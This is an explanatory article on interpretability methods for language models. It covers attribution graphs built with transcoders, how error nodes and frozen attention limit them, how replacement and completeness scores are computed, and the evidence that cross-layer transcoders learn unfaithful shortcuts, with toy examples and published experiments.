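Even an exact accounting is not a full explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes this point about its own attribution graphs, which it builds from pieces of a model's weights instead of transcoder features. Such a graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a given input, but not the function that relates them, so nobody could compute the output from the graph without the original model.

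### Why error nodes have no inputs

An error node sends its stored vector $e$ to later nodes, so it has outgoing edges. It has no incoming edges, because the local replacement model keeps $e$ constant whatever happens in earlier layers.

In the original model, the error equals $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, and $x$ depends on everything the model computed up to that point. Storing the error as a constant removes this dependence. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". A researcher who traces "an" backwards and reaches an error node learns the layer, the token and the size of the contribution, but not what information it carried or where that information came from.

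The missing causes can also make the graph understate a word's influence. Suppose the word "financial" strongly influenced the output, but mainly through something the transcoders failed to learn. The graph would show a strong error node and little influence from "financial".

### Measuring influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues summarise it by measuring how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the values so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The result is a matrix $A$ with a row for each target node and a column for each source node.

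An entry of $A$ is the share of a node's direct input that comes from another node. The entries of $A^2$ give the influence along two-step paths, those of $A^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum stops after a limited number of terms, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones.

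We can read the entries of $B$ as probabilities. Suppose a walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The entry of $B$ for the output and another node is the chance that the walk passes through that node. Only tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every walk ends at one of them.

The replacement score is the chance that the walk ends at a token. It is high when most of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features.

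The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs instead. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of each node's input edges that come from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - E_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $E_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $w_t$ is the node's influence on the output.

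### A small graph

Suppose a graph has one output, one feature, one token and two error nodes. The output gets 0.75 of its input from the feature and 0.25 from the first error node. The feature gets 0.5 of its input from the token and 0.5 from the second error node.

| Node | Path to the output | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Direct | 0.75 |
| First error node | Direct | 0.25 |
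| Token | Through the feature | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Second error node | Through the feature | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |

The replacement score is 0.375, the token's influence. The other 0.625 comes from the error nodes.

For completeness, only the output and the feature have inputs to count. The output has a weight of 1 and takes 0.75 of its input from non-error nodes. The feature has a weight of 0.75 and takes 0.5 from non-error nodes. The score is

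$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.75} = \frac{1.125}{1.75} \approx 0.64$$

This follows the definition above, because the fraction is undefined for nodes without input edges. It gives the output node a weight equal to its probability, here 1, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune edges. A program that also included the token and error nodes, and counted each as fully complete because it has no error in its input, would return 0.77 for the same graph.

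Completeness is much higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. Half of the feature's input is unexplained, but completeness still counts the full 0.75 that the output receives from that feature. The replacement score counts only the half of that 0.75 that traces back to the token.

Both scores ignore whether an edge is positive or negative. If a feature receives +5 from another feature, +4 from a token and −3 from an error node, the error counts as a quarter of the feature's input, just as it would if it had contributed +3. The scores measure how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes, but not whether the errors pushed toward the output or against it.

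### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues publish example graphs comparing two replacement models, each with 10 million features, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via". Their research model completes the prompt with "telephone".

| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores come from a single prompt that Ameisen and colleagues chose as representative. Error nodes are the source of 39% of the influence on "telephone" with the CLT and 63% with per-layer transcoders.

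The two completeness scores are nearly equal, so the individual nodes in the two graphs have about the same share of error in their inputs. The replacement scores differ much more, and path length could account for nearly all of the gap. If 80% of every node's input came from non-error nodes, the chance of reaching a token without hitting an error after 2.3 steps would be

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$$

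and the same calculation for per-layer transcoders, with 78% and 3.7 steps, gives about 0.40. The path lengths come from a different prompt, the analogy prompt in the section on how replacement models are built, so the close match with 0.61 and 0.37 is partly luck. Still, the CLT's graph probably has the higher replacement score because it has fewer steps, each with its own chance of error, and not because it has much less error at each step. That makes the graph easier to trace, but it helps with the original model only if the shortcuts are ones the original model takes.

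Activating more features per token can also raise the replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues scored four transcoder designs for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 100 prompts. The JumpReLU version had the second-highest replacement score despite having the worst reconstruction error. It averaged 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for their own method, and they attribute its high score to the additional paths these features provide around the error nodes. Their method scored only 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a version that gave every layer the same number of active features.

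Shabalin and Piotrowski classify the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, like squared error, separate from measures of how well the whole replacement model matches the original. The distinction is useful because readers could take the name to mean the second kind of measure. The score is computed on the local replacement model, whose outputs always match the original's, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that the transcoders could replace the MLPs 61% of the time.

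### What pruning removes

A full graph is too large to read, so researchers remove the least influential parts. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

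To measure how much removing nodes reduces completeness, they recompute it with the removed nodes counted as errors. They report results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to this graph comes from error nodes or from nodes that pruning removed. Reducing that share to 13% would take more than four times as many nodes.

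The diagrams that readers see are usually smaller than the pruned graph, because researchers choose its most interesting nodes, group similar features together and name each group. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these final diagrams, because they leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as a feature that detects that the prompt is a math problem. Such omissions would be a fair reason for a low score, but without any score, readers have no way to tell whether a diagram leaves out only the dull parts or most of the computation.

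Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, scores the selected part of a graph. According to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions of the two scores count only influence that passes through features the user has grouped. A paper that bases its conclusion on a small diagram should report these scores next to those for the full graph. In the small graph above, a diagram without the error nodes would show a chain from the token through the feature to the output, but only 37.5% of the influence would follow that chain.

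### A refusal with no visible origin

On some prompts, the method fails almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written with scrambled spelling and random capital letters, for an office macro that searches for passwords. The model refused. The graph contained refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

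At least two explanations fit what the graph shows. The model may have decoded the scrambled words and detected a request for malware, or it may have refused because the words were scrambled. In the second case, it might also refuse a harmless request written the same way. Running such a request through the original model would help tell the two apart without any transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the result, because the prompt looks very different from the text on which they trained the CLT. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose. Error nodes may therefore be most common in the cases that safety researchers most want to explain.

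### Removing the errors from a circuit

Researchers can test whether errors matter to a computation by removing them from the running model. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in earlier work on sparse feature circuits, which are graphs built from SAE features. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, about 100 nodes in the small model Pythia-70M accounted for most of the model's behaviour on these tasks, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But removing the errors of the SAEs on the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

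Other researchers looked more closely at these errors in 2025, using Gemma 2 2B and a public set of SAEs. Their prompts were phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls" and not with the nearer noun. For each prompt they measured $m$, the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one, and computed

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{altered}} - m_{\text{baseline}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{baseline}}}$$

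The baseline is the model with every node in the graph replaced by its average over many prompts. $F$ is 1 if the altered model does as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than the baseline.

The researchers replaced the error nodes at the last token with their averages in the first 24 of the model's 26 layers. $F$ fell to 0.13, even though every SAE feature could still respond to the prompt. They then restored about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, and $F$ rose to between roughly 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment.

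Anthropic had proposed that a model may build up a feature gradually over several layers, which it calls cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one layer might then miss the unfinished stages. The researchers first suspected that the error nodes before layer 18 held unfinished stages of a single "plural subject" feature. If so, restoring that feature alone should have repaired the damage. It didn't, and they concluded that a sizable group of features in layers 18 and 19 might be built up this way.

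The researchers also considered a simpler hypothesis, that the earlier SAEs failed to learn some ordinary features, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Under either hypothesis, removing the errors would deprive layers 18 and 19 of information they need, and restoring the features in those layers would help. The researchers doubted the simpler hypothesis because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, even though agreement is a very common task. Their argument is reasonable, but Engels and colleagues found that SAEs of different sizes tend to fail in the same contexts, so SAEs at neighbouring layers might do so too.

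A third possibility, that removing the errors gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers replaced error nodes with their values from a sentence with a singular subject, the model's output shifted toward the singular verb. At least some of the errors must therefore contain information about the subject.

The same work shows that an average $F$ can be misleading. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.83 over all 50,538 prompts. $F$ was extreme on many of them because its denominator is close to zero when the original model barely prefers the correct verb. On the 16,433 prompts where the model clearly preferred the correct verb, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these and failed almost completely on the rest.

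We can't apply the size of these effects directly to transcoder graphs, because a transcoder's error contains only part of what one MLP layer added. In the SAE circuits, removing the errors on MLP and attention outputs did much less damage than removing those on the residual stream. But the errors in a transcoder graph carry 39% of the influence, so they may not be harmless.

### What frozen attention leaves out

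Error nodes mark where the transcoders' reconstruction is inaccurate. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the computation, but no node in the graph marks that omission.

An attention head first decides which tokens to attend to and then copies information from them. In simplified form, the score for attending from token $c$ to an earlier token $j$, and the head's output at $c$, are

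$$s_{cj} = x_c^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_c = \sum_j \alpha_{cj}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The model turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{cj}$ that add up to 1, and these weights make up the attention pattern. The local replacement model keeps the second formula but replaces the weights with recorded constants. Its graph can therefore show what a head copied from a token but not why the head attended to that token.

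Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which suggests that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. The graph omits the more interesting fact that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Researchers already understood this kind of copying, called induction, from studies of much simpler models, so on this prompt the newer method explains less than the older ones did.

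The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information determines where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain.

Frozen attention can also make an important word look irrelevant. When the research model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly influenced where the model attended, which the graph doesn't show.

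An attribution graph's failure to explain attention doesn't lower its replacement or completeness score. For example, a language model made only of attention layers can perform induction. It has no MLPs for transcoders to replace, so its attribution graph would have no error nodes and a replacement score of 1. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph would still not explain why the model attended to "Sally". A high score is reassuring about the MLP layers, but it doesn't show whether the important computation happened in attention.

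Standard graphs include only active features, so they also leave out suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that lead it to say it can't answer, and these switch off when the model recognises a name. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know why those features are off. Ameisen and colleagues identified these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". This works when researchers already suspect what to compare.

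### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. They write each token's residual stream as a sum of SAE features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error, and substitute both sums into the formula for the attention score:

$$s_{cj} = \Big(\sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_k a'_k v'_k + b + \varepsilon'\Big)$$

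Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the token that attends, and $a'_k$ and $v'_k$ are those of a feature at the token it attends to. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of features, so researchers can see which pairs raised the score. With 100 active features at each token, a single head has 10,000 pairs. The errors $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ also produce terms, which are as hard to interpret as error nodes.

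Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. This is hard with transcoders because the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using residual-stream SAEs at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer, but the effects of MLP layers are then no longer linear, as they were with transcoders. They also tried two alternatives, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

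On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", only within these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated.

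The method also found a mechanism that the older graphs would have hidden. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from fairly similar features on the word "banana". The heads that carried this input differed more clearly, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fit and another when it didn't. With attention frozen and the heads added together, a graph would have shown similar inputs leading to opposite answers without explaining why.

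A token's attention score explains only part of the attention pattern, because the pattern also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 5 gets most of the attention if the other scores are around 1, but very little if another token scores 9. Kamath and colleagues can compute the feature pairs for the other tokens too, but they still have to search those pairs by hand for the ones that matter.

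Other work studies attention without attribution graphs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which heads compare tokens into a few readable parts. These methods could help explain an edge that originates in an attention pattern, but they don't reduce the MLP errors.

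Training a sparse substitute for the attention layers would add attention to the replacement model, but also a new source of error. In Lorsa, the substitute discussed under reconstruction error, a substantial share of the parameters never became active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports far fewer inactive parameters and better reconstruction when Lorsa is initialized with directions the original attention heads already use.

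*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a more drastic approach, training the language model further so that its own attention becomes sparse. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind a graph edge took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model. Using them to explain the original model requires showing that the extra training did not change the relevant mechanism.

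Attempts to explain attention can also run into error nodes. Kamath and colleagues returned to the question about World War II and found that several heads attended to the option with an active "correct answer" feature. Suppressing that feature on option B and adding it to another option could change the model's answer. They then tried to trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question's mention of the war's end, but error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens, and the researchers could not trace the computation further.

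## How a replacement can give the same outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder with zero reconstruction error on the training data gives the same outputs on that data as the layer it replaces, but it may compute them differently and may give different outputs on other data.

Suppose an MLP squares its input, and the training data contains only 0 and 1. A transcoder that returns its input unchanged has zero error on that data, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. But given a 3, the MLP returns 9 and the transcoder returns 3.

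Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model takes the same steps as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues say that their training method cannot guarantee it, so they check for it after training by perturbing both models and comparing the effects.

### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Olah built his toy model around a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

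$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovered the network's own neurons almost exactly. It did so best with a tanh penalty like the one used for CLTs. With a penalty that adds up activations, the transcoder used its spare capacity to learn duplicate features.

Olah then made one data point appear again and again:

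$$p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$$

The network itself did not change, and it treats $p$ like any other input. But when $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that fires on $p$ and writes out $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they no longer fired on $p$.

An example with invented weights shows how this affects the outputs. It uses only the first three numbers and assumes that no input is negative. The memorisation feature is $\text{ReLU}(2(x_1+x_2+x_3) - 5)$, which adds its value to all three outputs. The feature for the first number is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, and the other two numbers have matching features.

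| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Active transcoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 |

The transcoder is exactly right on the repeated point and on each number alone, but returns less than half the correct values when two of the numbers occur together. If such pairs are rare in the data, they barely affect the average error.

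Memorising $p$ reduces the transcoder's sparsity penalty because the memorisation feature handles $p$ alone, while the network's own method needs three active features. Olah varied the strength of the penalty and the frequency of $p$, and found that their product determined whether memorisation features formed. The transcoder gains nothing from these features if there is no penalty, and too little to matter if $p$ is rare.

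Training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and website boilerplate. Language models probably memorise some of them, as Olah notes, and a transcoder should then have features for those passages. So a researcher who finds a memorisation feature in a transcoder can't tell from that alone whether the original model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

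In the example above, the network and the transcoder agree at $p$ but respond differently to a small change. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), while the transcoder returns (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). In the transcoder, each output depends on all three inputs.

The Jacobian records these dependencies. It is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

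$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between them to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The notation means that we square every entry of the difference and add up the results. Here the total is 27, even though the outputs at $p$ are identical.

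Comparing the weights directly would not work, because different weights can describe the same mechanism. We can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer does. These changes don't affect the Jacobian of a ReLU layer. It is a sum with one term for each active neuron, and each term combines the neuron's input weights with its output weights. Jacobians computed over many inputs also reflect which neurons are active together.

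Computing the full matrix is expensive. For one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 inputs and outputs, it has almost 590,000 entries per token. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. Up to a constant, the average over many random vectors is the same penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\,v\|_2^2$$

In the toy model, this removed the memorisation feature. The features for the three numbers in $p$ remained slightly distorted.

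Olah does not claim that this is the ideal solution. One problem is that a transcoder can lower the penalty without learning the right mechanism. A feature with very large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on activation strength, but it still contributes a large derivative. The tanh penalty discourages this because it is almost as large for a weakly active feature with large weights as for a strongly active one.

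Superposition means that a perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for that feature and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that reproduced all ten patterns would copy interference along with the mechanism, and nobody has a rule for separating the two.

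Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in Anthropic's 18-layer research language model. Agreement seemed to get worse as the transcoders got larger. Larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error, so transcoders may become less faithful even as this usual measure of progress improves. The result is preliminary, and the researchers had not repeated it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

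Sparsity limits how well a transcoder can match the original MLP's Jacobian, which describes how the outputs change in response to small changes in the input. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 directions of its input, whereas the original MLP may respond to many more. Olah's point about superposition suggests that some of this shortfall is harmless. The limit depends on the number of active features, so it would not explain a decline in the match among transcoders that differ only in total size. An alternative design replaces each feature with a small linear transformation that switches on and off, which can respond to more directions at once. It matched the original Jacobians substantially better with the same number of active units.

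### Addition by lookup table

Transcoders may often replace a general rule with many specific ones, and memorising a single point is an extreme case of this. On addition problems, they learn features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, a little like adding hours on a clock face. In an August 2025 overview, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure. They explain that the training objective rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry.

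A complete table of last digits needs only 55 entries, ignoring order, and gives the same last digit as the rule for every sum. The two accounts predict different results if somebody edits the model's internal representation of a number. If the model uses a helix, moving the representation slightly along it should shift the answer smoothly, but there is no particular reason to expect that if the model uses a table.

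It isn't clear that this counts as unfaithfulness. Olah distinguishes whether a transcoder captures the true mechanism from whether it describes that mechanism simply. Approximating a smooth curve with many separate features might be accurate but long-winded, which would make the model harder to understand without misleading anyone. Ameisen and colleagues, who found the addition features, regard them as coarse and fine versions of the clock method. Lindsey and colleagues call the lookup description "accurate in some sense" but think it misses important structure.

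In the GPT-2 experiment on war dates, Goodfire found that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gave a different account of how GPT-2 picks a later year than an earlier analysis of the model's own components. Some CLT features fired only for starting years close to 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help pick a later year. The overview attributes the narrow features to the pressure for sparsity, and suggests that a more general mechanism might appear if researchers compared graphs for many starting years.

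### A chain of Copenhagen features

A per-layer transcoder can misrepresent what happens inside one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also misrepresent how many layers a computation takes, because its features write directly to later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces them all with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, and it also makes tracing more reliable, because the path breaks if a per-layer transcoder misses one feature in it.

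But in the per-layer graph, some of the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. The original model may not work this way, since the interaction was found in another replacement model and could itself be an artefact.

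A single feature can fairly describe a chain of layers that all do the same thing. For example, seven layers that each strengthen the same Copenhagen signal act much like one large layer. But if one layer computes "Denmark" and a later layer uses that to compute something new, collapsing the chain into a single feature removes a step of the reasoning.

### Two steps turned into one

To show that CLTs can remove a real step, researchers need a network whose steps they already know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, uses a small network built by hand to compute

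$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible combinations. The first layer has four neurons that test whether the inputs in each pair differ, and the second layer has one neuron that tests whether both pairs do:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

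$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| $a, b, c, d$ | Pairs that differ | $e+f+g+h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Both | 2 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | One | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The original inputs stay in the residual stream, so the second layer also has access to them, but its neuron reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 combinations, and it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. It used only eight features, all in the first layer, with about two active on average. Four of them each detected one of the four combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four detected that the two values in one of the pairs were the same.

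The CLT had become a lookup table. Its treatment of the final answer resembles this formula, which is a simplification rather than the trained weights:

$$i = \sum_{s,\,t\, \in \{1,-1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

Each of the four terms equals 1 for one combination of inputs and 0 for the other fifteen, so the formula always gives the correct output without computing either XOR.

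An attribution graph of this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer. In the original network, cutting the connection from the first layer's neurons to the second layer stops the network from producing the answer. The CLT predicts that the cut would make no difference, because it computes the answer without the second layer's features.

A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network, with a similar number of active features, also reconstructed everything perfectly. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the whole expression was true, as in the original network. The shortcut was therefore not the only sparse solution, but the CLT's training did not penalize it.

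### Why extra decoders cost so little

The paper argues that common sparsity penalties favour such shortcuts. A CLT that has already activated a feature in the first layer can give it more decoder vectors and use it to reconstruct later layers as well, instead of activating another feature in a later layer. In a CLT that keeps only the *k* strongest features, the extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit, which applies only to the number of active features.

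Extra decoders add only a little to the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use. To calculate it, they join all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and penalise its length. Two vectors of length 1 make a joint vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the second adds only 0.41. The tanh function then makes the increase in the penalty smaller still. The table shows the penalty for a feature with one decoder vector of length 1, and how much reconstructing a second layer in each way would add. The strength is the activation multiplied by the constant $c$ in the penalty.

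| Strength | One feature, one decoder | Adding a second decoder | Adding a separate feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

For a strongly active feature, the second decoder costs about 200 times less than a new feature.

The researchers' preferred remedy is to measure each decoder vector's length separately and add the results, so that two vectors of length 1 count as 2. This will probably not be enough if the sum still goes through the same tanh function. At a strength of 1, the second decoder would add 0.20 to the penalty instead of 0.13, and at a strength of 3 it would still add only about 0.005. In an informal trial on CLTs for Qwen 3, the change made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. That would rule out the longest shortcuts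 and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

Size also limits shortcuts, because a lookup table grows much faster than the computation it replaces. With ten pairs instead of two, a network like the toy model would need 21 neurons, while a table of every true combination would need 1,024 entries. The researchers acknowledge that shortcuts like the toy CLT's may be infeasible in larger problems. But a CLT only needs entries for combinations that occur in its training data, so the risk of a shortcut is probably greatest for common phrases and repeated text.

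### Signs of shortcuts in real models

Nobody knows the true steps a language model takes, so the researchers could only look for signs of the same behaviour. They call this evidence preliminary.

In one experiment, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders were trained on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer. Both were tuned to have about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, the number stayed roughly the same across layers. This difference between layers therefore comes from the CLT's design, not from GPT-2's activations. But a CLT that only merged chains of repeated features would also need fewer features in later layers, so the result doesn't show that the CLT leaves out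 any real steps.

They also built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with a publicly available CLT and with per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. For each graph, they took the edges with positive weights and calculated what share of the total came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{n}\sum_{j \in E_l} w_j}{\sum_{l=0}^{L}\sum_{j \in E_l} w_j}$$

Here $E_l$ is the set of edges from features in layer $l$, $w_j$ is the weight of an edge, and $L$ is the last layer. With per-layer transcoders the share rose steadily through the model, while with the CLT nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The researchers report 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another, and the abstract of the ICML version doesn't show which is right.

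This measure is bound to favour early layers in a CLT because, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, an edge from a CLT feature combines the feature's effects through every layer it writes to. If a layer 1 feature affects the output mainly through what it writes at layer 20, that effect still counts towards layer 1. The two replacement models also came from different developers, so some of the gap between them may reflect how each was trained.

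### The MIT licence

The researchers' most detailed case is a passage that Gemma 2 2B has memorized from the MIT licence, a standard software licence. In the passage, "sell" follows the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model produces "sell".

With per-layer transcoders, the graph had two important groups of features in the late layers. One promoted forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other fired on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. Together they gave "sell" a probability of nearly 100%. The researchers concluded that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar here and adds a small memorised correction.

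The CLT graph also had features for "sell", but their input came mostly from features in layers 0 and 1 that identified particular tokens or fired on almost everything. The graph had no counterpart to the present-tense verb features. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the passage.

The researchers tested whether the verb features were specific to the licence. The features fired as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". In an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the model's predictions to words like "publishing" and "printing". This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B responds to these directions and that they are not merely part of a memorised licence.

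This evidence gives weaker support to the rest of the explanation. The features missed 9 of the 20 lists, so they aren't a complete detector of present-tense verbs. The CLT might also lack them because it was too small or poorly trained, rather than because its penalty favoured a shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about the licence and that the per-layer transcoders could be adding intermediate steps that the original model doesn't use. The safest conclusion is that the choice of transcoder can determine whether researchers report memorisation or grammar.

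A direct path in a graph may also be genuine rather than an artefact of the CLT, because a model can use direct and indirect routes to an answer at once. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the August 2025 overview describes a graph of Gemma 2 2B in which Dallas activates Texas features, which promote "Austin", while other paths go straight from Dallas to "Austin".

### Whether it matters if the outputs agree

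One reader of the CLT work argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads researchers to mispredict how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. He suggested testing the toy CLT with numbers other than 1 and −1.

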